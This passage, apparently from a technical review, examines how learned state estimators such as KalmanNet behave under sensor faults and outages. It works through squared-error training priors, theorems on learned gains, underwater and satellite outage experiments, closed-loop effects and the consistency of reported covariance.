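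AM-KNet halves the unscented filter's mean forward error on nuScenes, but the medians are equal, so the whole advantage comes from reducing large errors. Large errors matter most for certification, and AM-KNet still makes many of them. Its mean error is eight times its median, and the standard deviation is 7.9 metres.

The comparison probably makes the learned filter look better than it is. Mehrfard and colleagues state that they did not tune either classical filter intensively to these data, whereas AM-KNet was trained on other sequences from the same two collections. They also used the annotated boxes around each object to pick out its lidar and radar points, which leaves out some errors a real detector would make. The improvement over the original KalmanNet is hard to check because the tables label one row as the base KalmanNet, but the text discusses that row's numbers as AM-KNet's. The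 tests use ordinary traffic data with no deliberate sensor faults.

### What squared-error training aims at

KalmanNet and many other learned estimators train on the squared error between the estimate and the true state. The previous section showed that the conditional mean minimises this error, however the estimate is computed. So training pushes a network towards the conditional mean, which the Kalman filter computes exactly in the linear Gaussian case. The network averages over its training data instead of the assumed model that the Kalman filter uses.

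The share of sensor faults in those data affects the estimate even when the network performs perfectly. Suppose the prediction on the line has its usual variance of 3, and the innovation has a variance of 9 when the sensor is healthy. Occasionally, and independently of earlier steps, a fault makes the reading so noisy that the innovation variance rises to 100. The best correction is 3/9 of the innovation for a healthy reading and 3/100 for a faulty one.

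After an innovation of 9 metres, these corrections are 3 metres and 0.27 metres. The network doesn't know which applies, so the conditional mean weights them by the probability q that the reading is faulty:

correction = (1 − q) × 3 + q × 0.27.

An innovation of 9 metres is about 18 times as likely from a faulty reading as from a healthy one. If 1% of the training readings were faulty, the odds of a fault are 18 × 1/99, so q is 15% and the correction is about 2.6 metres. If 20% were faulty, the odds are 18 × 20/80, so q is 82% and the correction is about 0.8 metres. Here is the same calculation for other innovations.

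| Innovation | Kalman filter | Trained with 1% faults | Trained with 20% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.9 m |
| 6 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 9 m | 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 0.8 m |
| 12 m | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 15 m | 5.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

Each learned column is optimal for its own training data. The share of faults in that data acts as a prior, an assumption about how common faults are, fixed before the trip began. If the true share is 1%, the network trained with 20% faults has a mean squared error of 6.4 square metres after a 9-metre innovation, instead of the achievable 3.1. A test set with the same share of faults as the training set would not reveal the problem.

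Developers often add extra faults to the training data because recorded trips contain so few. This changes the prior probability of a fault that the network learns, and no single share of faulty examples suits every route, since interference is far more common over the Baltic than worldwide. A designer could make the fault probability an input to the network, but then someone has to supply the right value in operation.

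The kind of fault in the training data matters as much as the share of faults. A 6-metre bias produces a first innovation of about 6 metres, which the network trained with 1% faults corrects by 2.0 metres, just as the Kalman filter does. The faults in its training data were noisy readings scattered evenly around the truth, so it gives no protection against a sensor that is always off in the same direction.

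### From the target to the trained network

A trained network also falls short of its target, for four reasons.

The *model class* may not contain the conditional mean. A network has a fixed size and form, and a small one may be unable to reproduce the sharp drop in the second-to-last column of the table.

The *finite data* may contain too few rare cases. In 10,000 training steps with 1% faults, only about 64 innovations exceed 9 metres, 27 of them from healthy readings and 37 from faulty ones. The network learns about large innovations only from these examples. Because they make up less than 1% of the data, a network that handles them badly can still have a good average score.

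The optimisation may stop at a poor solution. Revach and colleagues warn that training KalmanNet on long trips can be unstable. They prefer to cut trips of, say, 3,000 steps into pieces of 100, train on those, and then tune the network on full trips.

The *changed conditions* gap arises when the conditions of real operation differ from those in training. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) notes that a filter trained on average squared error stays specialised to its training conditions. A larger network, more data from the same source and better optimisation all reduce the other gaps, but not this one. A sensor fault absent from the training data is one such change in conditions.

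### Theorems about learning a filter

The clearest theorems about learned estimators concern the simplest case, in which training adjusts only a constant gain. *Interpretable Gradient Descent for Kalman Gain* (Belabbas and Olshevsky, 2025) considers a linear system with constant matrices and adjusts the gain to reduce the mean squared innovation, which can be computed without a record of the true state. On the line, this quantity is 9 with the Kalman gain of 1/3 and about 9.3 with a gain of 1/2.

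They show that the slope of this loss is a product of two matrices. The first measures how strongly the estimation error shows up in later readings. The second is the covariance between the estimation error and the innovation, which is zero only at the Kalman gain. If the two were still correlated, the filter could use the innovation to reduce the error further. If the product is zero only when the covariance is zero, then the slope is zero only at the Kalman gain. Gradient descent then converges to that gain from any starting gain that keeps the filter stable, and the excess loss shrinks exponentially.

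The condition for this is that the pair (F, HF) is observable, meaning that without noise, the readings from the next step onwards would determine the present state. In ordinary observability, the present reading can be used as well. The two conditions are equivalent whenever F is invertible, as it is in the usual models of position and velocity.

Otherwise, gradient descent can leave a filter with a large error, as their counterexample shows. The state has two numbers, and the sensor measures the first. At each step, the first number becomes the old value of the second plus noise, and the second becomes fresh noise. The present value of the first number therefore never affects a later reading. The gain that corrects it never affects a later innovation, so gradient descent leaves that gain at its starting value. The Kalman gain is 2/3 and gives an error variance of 0.67. A gain of 5 gives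 an error variance of 57 but exactly the same innovations, so an engineer could not tell the two filters apart from their innovations alone.

The theorem assumes the exact average loss, so it doesn't cover the finite-data case. It applies to a single gain matrix, not to the thousands of weights in a network like KalmanNet's.

Ye and colleagues prove a limit on estimators that learn while they operate. They measure *regret*, the learner's total squared error minus that of a Kalman filter with the true model. When the learner only has to predict the next reading, their algorithm keeps the regret after T steps to the order of log T, so the average excess error per step approaches zero. When the learner has to estimate the state and sees only the readings, the regret grows at least in proportion to T under any algorithm.

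The reason is that different systems can produce the same readings. Without commands, a vehicle at 40 metres whose sensor reports its position gives the same reading as a vehicle at 80 metres whose sensor reports half of it. If the disturbances scale in the same way, no number of readings can separate the two, so the learner needs some outside reference. When Ye and colleagues allow a limited number of more informative measurements of the state, the regret falls to order √T.

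For a vehicle, the training data must therefore include true positions, for example from a better sensor on a test vehicle. It also casts doubt on estimators that keep adapting in operation. KalmanNet can train without true states by predicting the next reading, but Shlezinger and colleagues say that this relies on full knowledge of the motion and sensor models. That knowledge is missing during a sensor fault, because the sensor model is then wrong.

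A third kind of theorem concerns stability, meaning that the error doesn't grow without limit. Hu, Wu and Pan (2020), in *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning State Estimator*, train a network to supply the gain, together with a second network that acts as a Lyapunov function. This function is large when the error is large and must fall, on average, from step to step. If it does, apart from a small remainder, the mean squared error shrinks exponentially to a fixed level. The theorem holds for nonlinear systems and non-Gaussian noise.

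Two of its conditions are hard to check. The first is that the errors settle into a single long-run distribution, which Hu and colleagues assume and call an open question in general. The second is that the Lyapunov function falls as required. Training penalises violations on simulated samples, which makes them less likely but doesn't prove there are none. The guarantees for classical nonlinear filters are not much stronger. Hu and colleagues point out that the known results for the extended and unscented Kalman filters require small initial errors and little noise.

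Even if all the conditions hold, a bound on the mean squared error only weakly limits the probability of rare, large errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, a mean squared error of 2 square metres guarantees only that the probability of an error beyond 30 metres is at most 2/900, or about 0.2%. Proving the illustrative claim's probability of one in ten million this way would require a root-mean-square error of less than a centimetre.

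### Does certification need optimality?

None of these theorems shows that a trained network is optimal under the conditions it will meet, let alone under sensor faults. It is tempting to conclude that no authority could certify one. The argument goes like this:

1. A certificate needs evidence that large errors are very rare in the stated conditions.
2. Testing alone cannot supply it, because it would take too long.
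3. The evidence must therefore include a theorem about the estimator's error.
4. For the Kalman filter, the optimality theorem does this job.
5. No such theorem holds for a trained network.
6. So nobody can certify a trained network as a state estimator.

The first two premises are sound. The third is a little too strong, because the theorem could be about a separate monitor that checks the estimator. The main mistake is in the fourth, because the optimality theorem is about the average error, while a certificate is about rare, large errors.

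A filter on the line that uses a gain of 1/2 at every step is suboptimal, with an error variance of 2.33 instead of 2. After a dropout of twenty steps, the variance is 22.3 and the chance of an error beyond 30 metres is about 2 in ten billion, much the same as for the Kalman filter, so this filter also satisfies the illustrative claim. The calculation is possible because the filter is linear and the noise is Gaussian, which makes the error Gaussian too, and its variance then determines how rare large errors are. A network's output is not linear in its readings, so its errors can have a small variance and still include a few enormous ones.

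A defender of learned estimators can also object that the classical guarantee no longer holds when it is most needed, during a fault that nobody modelled, such as the bias and the drift on the line. If neither kind of estimator has a guarantee during such a fault, the lack of one can't be a reason to reject only the learned estimator.

This is right about the guarantee, but an engineer can still work out in advance how the classical filter will fail. On the line, a short calculation covers every bias and drift. The mean error caused by a fault is a weighted sum of the past biases, and the weights never add up to more than 1. Doubling the bias therefore doubles the mean error, which never exceeds the largest bias so far, regardless of the vehicle's position or the noise.

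That arithmetic doesn't work for a learned gain. In the table above, the network trained with 1% faults corrects the estimate by 2.6 metres when the innovation is 9 metres, but by only 1.0 metre when it is 12, so a larger fault can do less damage than a smaller one. A test with biases of 5 and 15 metres wouldn't show what happens at 9. A recurrent network's response also depends on its memory when the fault begins, so the engineer would have to consider every possible history as well.

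The contrast between classical and learned estimators is weaker in practice than in the one-dimensional example. An extended Kalman filter isn't linear either, and its gain depends on its own estimate. A filter that rejects innovations beyond 9 metres corrects by 3 metres just below the threshold and not at all just above it. An analysis also helps only if someone does it. Schiaparelli's estimator was simple enough to analyse by hand, but nobody worked out what would happen if the saturation flag stayed set for a second.

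Some learned designs can be analysed too. Suppose a designer clips a network's gain on the line to between 0.2 and 1, and suppose that the disturbance never exceeds 3 metres and the sensor noise never exceeds 8. If the error is at most 20 metres before a step, the prediction is off by at most 23, and the corrected estimate by at most 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 8 = 20 metres. A larger gain only lowers this figure. So as long as readings arrive, an error that starts within 20 metres stays there, whatever the network outputs. A 6-metre bias raises the limit to 26 metres, still inside the 30 of the claim. (Gaussian noise has no strict maximum, so in the example the bound would hold only with some probability.)

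The minimum gain that the proof requires also forces the estimator to respond to faulty readings. With a gain of at least 0.2, an innovation of 200 metres from a spoofed signal moves the estimate by at least 40 metres, even if the network has learned to ignore such readings. Allowing a gain of zero would let the network reject them, but it would also let it reject every good reading, and the bound would no longer hold. A network that maps readings straight to the state has no gain to clip, so a bound for that design has to come from a proof about the network itself or from a separate system that checks its output.

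## How learned estimators and AI controllers behave when a sensor fails

Most of what engineers know about how learned estimators behave under sensor faults comes from experiments, because few theorems cover that case. In a typical experiment, researchers delete or alter sensor readings in a recording of a real trip and measure how much worse the estimate becomes.

Papers tend to use "robustness" and "resilience" for any of three different abilities. Bridging a gap means estimating the position when no reading arrives. Resisting a wrong reading means keeping the position estimate near 40 metres along a line when the prediction is 40 and the sensor reports 70. Coping with an untrained fault means handling a gap or wrong reading of a kind absent from the training data. A network can learn to bridge gaps from thousands of deleted readings and still follow a spoofed reading, because the spoofed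 reading looks like the ones it learned to use.

### Missing Doppler beams under water

Much of the recent evidence comes from underwater vehicles. They receive no satellite signals, so they navigate with inertial sensors and a Doppler velocity log, which sends four beams of sound to the seabed and measures the speed along each beam from the frequency shift of the echo. The four readings y depend on the vehicle's velocity v through

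y = Hv + n,

where each row of the 4 × 3 matrix H is the direction of one beam and n is noise. The standard least-squares solution is v̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy.

Velocity has three components, so this solution needs at least three beams. A log can lose beams when fish block them, the seabed is uneven or the vehicle manoeuvres sharply. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (Damari, Yampolsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loosely coupled filter computes the velocity first, so it gets no correction from two beams. A tightly coupled filter uses each beam separately. With one or two beams it still drifts, but more slowly than a loosely coupled filter.

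Sahoo and Klein (2026), in *DVL-DeepONet*, trained a network to compute the velocity from the last two log readings and the inertial data. They used recordings from thirteen trips of about 400 seconds each by the University of Haifa's vehicle Snapir in the Mediterranean. They kept two trips for testing and added artificial noise to the log readings. In one test they also deleted one or two beams from every second reading. The table gives the root-mean-square velocity errors in metres per second.

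| Test | Classical method | Earlier network | DVL-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy beams, with inertial data | 0.129 (least squares) | 0.123 (BeamsNetV1) | 0.105 |
| Noisy beams, no inertial data | 0.129 (least squares) | 0.300 (BeamsNetV2) | 0.096 |
| One or two beams missing | 1.798 (extended loosely coupled filter) | 0.183 (MissBeamNet) | 0.108 |

With beams missing, DVL-DeepONet is almost as accurate as with all four. (The paper's text gives 0.114, but its table gives 0.108.) However, Sahoo and Klein deleted beams from both the training and test data, so the network was trained on this fault. The gaps were also very short. The DVL delivers one reading per second, and only every second reading lost beams, so one of the network's two input readings was always complete. The inertial data also stayed intact, as in the similar set-up of *NAViLoss* (2026), so neither set-up covers the loss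 of both sensors.

The classical filter's error of 1.8 metres per second is suspiciously large. The two test trips covered 1,567 metres in about 800 seconds, so an estimator that always reported zero speed would be off by about 2 metres per second. With only one beam missing, least squares on the other three would be off by roughly 0.18 metres per second at this noise level. The network's large improvement over the classical filter is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Its improvement of about 40% over MissBeamNet, which fills in the missing beams and then applies least squares, is more informative.

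The measured benefit of a network depends heavily on the baseline. The earlier *Seamless Underwater Navigation with Limited Doppler Velocity Log Measurements* (Cohen and Klein, 2024) used a network to fill in two or three missing beams and passed the result to an ordinary filter. Its error was 96.15% lower on average than that of the standard loosely and tightly coupled filters but, according to Damari and colleagues, only 12.41% lower than that of a model-based method of filling in the beams. If the network method had an error of 1, the standard filters would have an error of about 26 and the model-based method about 1.14. Nearly all of the gain over the standard filters therefore came from filling in the beams rather than from using a network to do it.

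A network's advantage can also shrink or disappear in a later comparison. Damari and colleagues report that both versions of BeamsNet improved on least squares by more than 60%. In Sahoo and Klein's tests, the version with inertial data improved on least squares by only 5%, and the version without inertial data had more than twice the error of least squares. Different noise levels, training or trips might explain the discrepancy. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't, since Klein is an author of all three papers. A certification authority that received only the first result would greatly overestimate what the network adds.

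### Complete outages

In *Transformer-Based Robust Underwater Inertial Navigation in Prolonged Doppler Velocity Log Outages*, Yampolsky, Cohen and Klein (2025) removed all Doppler velocity log readings for 30, 40 or 50 seconds. They trained a network on eleven Snapir missions and tested it on two others. During an outage, the network predicts the velocity the log would have measured, and an extended Kalman filter uses the prediction as if it were a real reading. This reduced the velocity error by up to 63% and the final position error by up to 95% compared with pure inertial navigation.

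This test goes beyond the training data. In training, the network always received three real log readings and four seconds of inertial data, and had to supply only the next log reading. Three seconds into an outage, the last three readings are all missing, so the network has to work from older readings or its own earlier outputs. The network still helps during such long outages, which is evidence that it learned something more general than filling in a single reading.

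The evidence is limited, though, because the "up to" figures are best cases and pure inertial navigation is an easy baseline to beat. An underwater vehicle on a steady course changes speed slowly, so a filter that held the last measured velocity might also do well.

Researchers test satellite outages in the same way. *BLENDS* (2026) withholds satellite readings for 10 seconds at random points in recorded quadrotor flights. As a smoother, it can use readings from after the gap, but an estimator that feeds a controller has to produce its estimate during the gap. *A brain-inspired information fusion method for enhancing robot GPS outages navigation* (2026) describes a car test in an open playground in China. Its new network drifted less than other neural networks during selected outages, but that comparison can't show whether a well-tuned classical filter would have done as well.

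All these outages are short compared with those caused by real interference, after which some airliners' receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. Accelerometer errors make the position error grow with the square of the elapsed time, so success over 50 seconds does not show that a method would work for half an hour.

Deleting readings from a recording also simulates an unusually clean fault, because the readings are good right before and right after the gap. A jammed receiver may give poor readings before it loses the signal, and a spoofed one can give false positions after it seems to have recovered. An estimator that passes the deletion test may still start a real outage from a corrupted estimate.

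A learned estimator can handle sensor gaps it never saw in training if it keeps the classical cycle of prediction and correction. *Learning Soft Robot Dynamics using Differentiable Kalman Filters and Spatio-Temporal Embeddings* (Liu, Ikemoto and colleagues, 2023) trained a filter with learned motion and sensor models on gap-free data from a soft robot arm, then withheld all sensor readings for random parts of 20-second trials. During the gaps, the filter skipped its correction step and continued with the learned motion model, while its uncertainty grew until readings returned. This shows that the method works in principle, but the paper gives no error figures for the gaps, and the arm is bolted down, so unlike a vehicle it can't get lost.

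### Readings that are wrong

Experiments with wrong readings are much rarer, and the noise tests in the table above come closest. Sahoo and Klein gave every beam a scale error of 0.7%, a bias of 0.001 metres per second and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.042 metres per second. At Snapir's average speed of about 1.9 metres per second, the scale error is 0.013 metres per second. The bias is about a fortieth of the noise. Almost all of the least-squares error therefore comes from the noise, and the network's 18% improvement is mainly evidence that it averages noise better.

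The scale error and the bias also had fixed values. If the training data contained the same values, as the paper's description suggests, the network could learn to correct for them much as an engineer calibrates a sensor. Correcting for a new bias that develops mid-trip is a different problem.

A harder test would corrupt a single beam. Because the beams are symmetrical, the readings from one opposite pair add up to the same value as those from the other pair, whatever the vehicle's velocity. In symbols,

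y₁ + y₃ = y₂ + y₄, apart from noise.

A large error in one beam breaks this equality, but the equality alone can't be used to identify the faulty beam. An equal bias on all four beams leaves it intact. Sahoo and Klein injected this kind of bias, so their test didn't require the network to detect disagreement between beams.

Their training method might even worsen the effect of such a fault. Besides the velocity error, it penalises any difference between the beam readings and the readings that the estimated velocity implies. This keeps the estimate physically plausible when the readings are roughly right, but it could also pull the estimate towards a reading that is badly wrong.

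### When the estimate steers the vehicle

The underwater experiments and *BLENDS* all replay recorded trips. The learned estimate never steered the vehicle, which had already completed the trip with working sensors. When the estimate does steer the vehicle, an error in it also changes where the vehicle goes and what its sensors measure next.

An engineer can safely ignore this loop when the separation principle holds, as it does for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. The best controller then has the form

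u = −L x̂,

where L is the control gain that would be best if the state were known. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls this the certainty-equivalence principle, because the controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state.

The vehicle on a line shows why this works. Suppose the controller's goal is to minimize the vehicle's expected squared distance from 0. The best command is −x̂, which makes the new position equal to the old estimation error plus the disturbance, with a variance of 2 + 1 = 3. If the controller had the true position, the variance would be 1. The difference of 2 is the estimator's error variance, which no command can reduce because commands cancel out of the estimation error. Information about the estimate's uncertainty therefore wouldn't improve the controller's commands.

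That changes when the cost isn't quadratic. Suppose the vehicle should get as close as possible to a wall, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being past it. With an error variance of 2, the estimated position must stay 4.4 metres from the wall. After a twenty-step dropout, the variance is 22 and the distance must be 14.5 metres. A policy that receives only x̂ can't adjust the distance in this way, because x̂ doesn't include the variance. In general, as Zhu explains, the controller may need the whole belief state, meaning the probability of every possible state given the readings and actions so far.

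A learned estimator adds another problem, because its error can depend on where the vehicle is. Suppose a network estimates a drone's distance x from its track using camera images, and that all the training images come from near the track. The network has a fixed error of b metres and also misses a share a of the true distance, because it has never seen images from far away:

x̂ = (1 − a)x − b.

If the controller commands −x̂, the next distance is ax + b. When a is below 1, the drone settles at b/(1 − a) metres from the track.

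| Share of the distance missed | Error on the track | Final distance from the track | Final distance if a sensor fault raises b to 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| 50% | 2 m | 4 m | 12 m |
| 90% | 2 m | 20 m | 60 m |

On a recorded flight along the track, all three networks would have the same error of 2 metres. In closed loop, the worst of them ends up 20 metres from the track, and a modest sensor fault increases that to 60 metres. If *a* reached 1, the distance would grow without limit. Testing on recordings can't reveal this unless the recordings include flights well away from the track.

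A learned policy, like a learned estimator, can be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Policies often learn by imitation, in which training adjusts the policy to give high probability to a demonstrator's actions. Zhu notes that such a policy approximates the demonstrator on histories represented in the training data. Demonstrators with working sensors seldom end up 20 metres off the track, so the data contains few examples of how to act there. The estimator and the policy can then both be outside their training data at once, with each one's errors moving the other's inputs further from that data.

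A hidden sensor bias, by contrast, may cause no visible anomaly. On the line, a biased sensor leaves the vehicle 6 metres off target while the estimate stays near 0. The policy receives familiar inputs and takes familiar actions, so a monitor that checks only for unusual policy inputs would not detect the bias.

### Training the policy and the estimator together

One remedy is to train the estimator and the policy together in simulation, so that the training data include states that the policy reaches through estimation errors. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) did this for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*. They studied actuator failures that disable one or two legs, but these failures also undermine conventional state estimation, because a robot that drags its body violates the estimator's assumptions about which parts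 touch the ground.

An estimator, a fault detector and a policy train at the same time. The estimator computes the body's velocity from recent joint positions, joint speeds, accelerations and rotation rates, together with a map of the terrain. The fault detector uses the same inputs to identify which legs have failed. The policy contains a separate expert network for each fault condition, and the detector's output selects which one controls the robot.

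Turrisi and colleagues compared this policy with a single network across 8,192 simulated robots. The two performed about equally without a fault, but the experts earned higher rewards with one leg disabled, and their advantage was largest with both hind legs disabled. A real robot running the policy crossed rocky ground on all its legs, walked on flat ground using only its forelegs, and crossed the rocks again on three legs.

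This shows that the approach can work on hardware, but the paper reports neither velocity errors nor the number of trials on the real robot. It also doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because it doesn't test a separately trained estimator. Unlike the experts, the single network apparently didn't receive the diagnosis of which leg had failed, which may explain some of the experts' advantage.

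Every fault in the tests was also in the training data. The detector must assign every input to one of the conditions it was trained on, so it could classify a broken joint sensor as a failed leg and activate an expert that stops relying on a healthy leg. Simulating sensor faults during training would help with the faults designers anticipate, but it would require many more simulated robots because each expert is trained only on its own fault condition. Turrisi and colleagues already needed more than 16,000 parallel simulations for four conditions.

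### A policy that detects its own failures

A policy can also stop when a fault occurs that was not in its training data. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds this ability to navigation policies that learn by imitation and map camera images to target speeds without a separate state estimator. The training data are 30 hours of driving by human operators and contain no failures.

InFeR retrains the policy so that it compresses each image into a short list of numbers, each with a mean μ and a variance s². Training rewards the policy for keeping what it needs to choose the right action, and penalises each number by

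½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Familiar images therefore tend to get a low total penalty and unfamiliar ones a high one. If the total exceeds a threshold set from normal trips, InFeR treats the image as a failure. It then works out which part of the image raised the total and turns the robot away from it or retraces its last movements. If several attempts fail, the robot stops and asks for help.

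Wang and colleagues tested two policies, GNM and DECISION, on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, with 20 trials per failure type. They also tested a version of DECISION that detects failures but chooses its recovery movements at random. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot both detected the failure and responded correctly.

| Failure | GNM | DECISION | DECISION, random recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
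| Blacked-out camera images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | not tested | 95% | 75% |
| Obstacles with a nearby way out | not tested | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Unreachable goal | 95% | not tested | not tested |

Only the first row covers a sensor fault. The whole system, running on a physical robot, succeeded on this fault even though it was absent from the training data. But the correct response was to stop and ask for help, so the result doesn't show whether the system can navigate without a camera. Random recovery does just as well because no movement can restore the images.

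In every trial, the robot also took 5 seconds to ask for help when using DECISION and 10 seconds when using GNM, presumably because it first used up its recovery attempts. A walking robot can usually move blindly for that long safely, but a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 100 to 200 metres.

Twenty successes in twenty trials show only that the failure probability is below about 15%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the trials are independent samples of the fault that matters. A black image is the same everywhere, so the twenty trials largely repeat a single test. It is also one of the easiest camera faults to detect, because it looks unlike anything in the training data. A frozen camera would be harder to detect, because it keeps delivering a normal image of a place the robot has already left.

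## Whether the reported uncertainty matches the real error

A large estimation error does less harm if the estimator reports that its error may be large, because the controller can then slow down or keep its distance. With a reported error variance of 2 square metres, the vehicle in the previous section could stop at an estimated 4.4 metres from the wall and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being past it. If an undetected 6-metre bias makes the wall seem farther away than it is, the filter reports the same variance and the vehicle stops at the same estimated distance, but the chance that it is past the wall is about 87%.

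An estimator is *consistent* if the covariance it reports matches its actual errors. It doesn't have to be accurate, since an estimator with large errors is still consistent if it reports a correspondingly large covariance. Even an estimator with small errors is inconsistent if the covariance it reports implies smaller ones.

### The normalised error

The usual measure of consistency is the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES. With e for the estimation error and P for the reported covariance,

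NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e,

which on the line is just e²/P. If the errors have mean zero and the reported covariance is right, the expected value is the number of quantities in the state, so it is 1 on the line. A higher average means that the estimator is overconfident, and a lower one that it overstates its errors.

Once the 6-metre bias has fully entered the estimate, the error has a mean of 6 metres and a variance of 2, so its expected square is 36 + 2 = 38. The filter still reports a variance of 2, so the expected NEES is 38/2 = 19. The table shows the expected NEES from the start of the bias. The third column gives the corresponding ratio from the innovation test. The last column gives the *coverage*, here the share of cases in which the filter's 95% interval, 2.8 metres either side of the estimate, contains the true position.

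| Step after the bias begins | Expected NEES | Expected innovation ratio | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 5 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 1% |

By the tenth step, the innovations look normal, but the interval almost always misses the true value. Only the NEES shows the problem, and calculating it requires the true state, which is not available in operation. The estimator then has only the values in the third column.

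A tester needs to know how far the average NEES can differ from its ideal value by chance. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) uses the standard result that, for N independent test runs of a consistent filter with n quantities in the state, the sum of the NEES values at a given step follows a chi-squared distribution with N × n degrees of freedom. With 300 runs on the line, a consistent filter's average should fall between 0.80 and 1.22 in 99% of tests.

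The average NEES can fall inside that range even when the filter misreports its uncertainty on individual trips. Suppose a filter always reports a variance of 2, but the error variance is 0.2 on half of the trips and 3.8 on the rest. The average NEES is the ideal value of 1, yet on the trips with the larger variance, the 95% interval misses the vehicle about 15% of the time.

### Where a learned filter gets its covariance

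KalmanNet learns the gain directly and reports no covariance. The simplest remedy is to give a network extra outputs for the variances, but then the training loss has to reward accurate ones. Squared error doesn't, because it doesn't depend on the reported variance. *GINIO* (2026), a paper on inertial odometry, compared two kinds of covariance output on networks trained with squared error. One overstated the errors so much that its uncertainty regions covered nearly every case, and the other understated them.

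Most designs therefore train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which on the line comes down to

e²/P + ln P.

The first term penalizes a variance that is too small, and the second penalizes one that is too large. If the mean squared error is 2, the average loss is 1.69 for a reported variance of 2, 2.00 for a variance of 1, and 1.89 for a variance of 4. Training therefore pushes the reported variance towards the mean squared error, but only as measured on the training data. Even with this loss, a network that maps readings straight to the state may not report its uncertainty accurately. According to *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023), such networks often track poorly and predict their own errors unreliably.

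Another approach keeps the learned gain K and calculates the error variance P from it, using the sensor's noise variance R. In a one-dimensional Kalman filter, P = K × R, so a gain of 1/3 and a noise variance of 6 give an error variance of 2. According to *Bayesian KalmanNet*, this requires an exact sensor model and, for KalmanNet, an exact R. The sensor readings must also reflect every quantity whose variance is wanted.

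A sensor fault breaks the second requirement, and the better the network adapts its gain, the more overconfident the filter becomes. If the noise variance rises from 6 to 24 and the network responds optimally by lowering its gain to 0.18, the true error variance rises from 2 to 4.4. The reported variance falls from 2 to 1.1 because the formula still uses the old R.

### Recursive KalmanNet and a change in the noise

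Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, avoid the need for R by learning the part of the covariance that depends on it. They work at Exail, a French company that makes navigation systems. Their starting point is Joseph's formula, which gives the error variance for any gain, including a bad one. On the line it is

Pₖ = (1 − K)² Pₖ₋₁ + [(1 − K)² Q + K² R].

The first term carries over the old error and depends only on the gain and the last reported variance, so the filter can compute it exactly. The bracket contains the two noise variances, which are unknown, so a second network estimates the bracket as a whole. With a gain of 1/3, the first term is 0.89 and the bracket should be 1.11, for a total of 2. The second network outputs a square root of the bracket (for matrices, a Cholesky factor), which is then squared so that the estimate can't be negative. Both networks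 are trained together on the log-likelihood.

Mortada and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving along a line, with a position sensor whose noise switched at random between two levels, one with ten times the variance of the other. They trained on 1,000 series of 150 steps and tested on 1,000 more. The state held position and speed, so the ideal average NEES was 2. Across five noise settings, the average NEES was between 1.9 and 2.2 for Recursive KalmanNet and between 3.2 and 27 for Cholesky KalmanNet, an earlier design by Ko and Shafieezadeh. Mortada and colleagues attribute the higher values to Cholesky KalmanNet's training, which gave the covariance a weight of 5% and accuracy a weight of 95%.

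These are good numbers, but an ordinary Kalman filter that used the average noise variance scored 2.0 in all five settings, though its estimates were somewhat less accurate in four of them. Learning removed the need to supply the noise variances to get a consistent covariance, which is useful only if the covariance stays consistent when the noise changes.

The same group tested that in a French companion paper with the same main title, *Recursive KalmanNet* (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025). They simulated a position sensor whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 for 75 steps and 1.75 from then on, a fivefold jump. They trained one network on exactly this jump and two others on series that each had constant noise at one of two levels. The table shows the average NEES, which should again ideally be 2, five steps before the jump and five steps after it. The last column shows the mean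 squared error after the jump as a multiple of the best achievable.

| Filter | NEES before | NEES after | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the true noise | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Kalman filter with a fixed guess | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Network trained on the jump | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Network trained on levels 0.6 and 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Network trained on levels 0.19 and 1.91 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

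With 1,000 test series, chance would move a consistent filter's value by only about 0.06, so 1.4 and 3.2 are clear failures. The networks erred in opposite directions because of their training noise levels. The real noise before the jump was 0.35. The first network was trained only on noise of 0.6 or more and overstated its errors, while the second had trained on 0.19 and understated them. Falcon and colleagues conclude that the networks learned only covariances like those in training, and that these do not always represent the real errors.

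They judge the accuracy more favourably, and the results support half of that judgement. Before the jump, all three networks match the optimal filter. The two networks trained without a jump also respond to it by lowering their gains. Five steps after the jump, though, their squared error is about two and a half times that of the network trained on it, and slightly higher than that of the Kalman filter with a fixed guess. A rise in noise is among the mildest sensor faults, since the readings are still right on average. The covariance was almost perfect when the test noise matched the training noise, but even this mild fault was enough to make it inaccurate.

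### Corrections with limits

Ko and Shafieezadeh leave more of the classical filter in place. Their Unscented KalmanNet runs an ordinary unscented Kalman filter, covariance included, and lets two networks adjust it within limits. One network rescales the noise covariances that an engineer supplied, and can scale each variance to between a tenth and fifty times its original value. The other adds a correction to the filter's gain, up to a limit proportional to the gain's size. Both networks start at zero correction, so before training the system is the same as the unscented filter.

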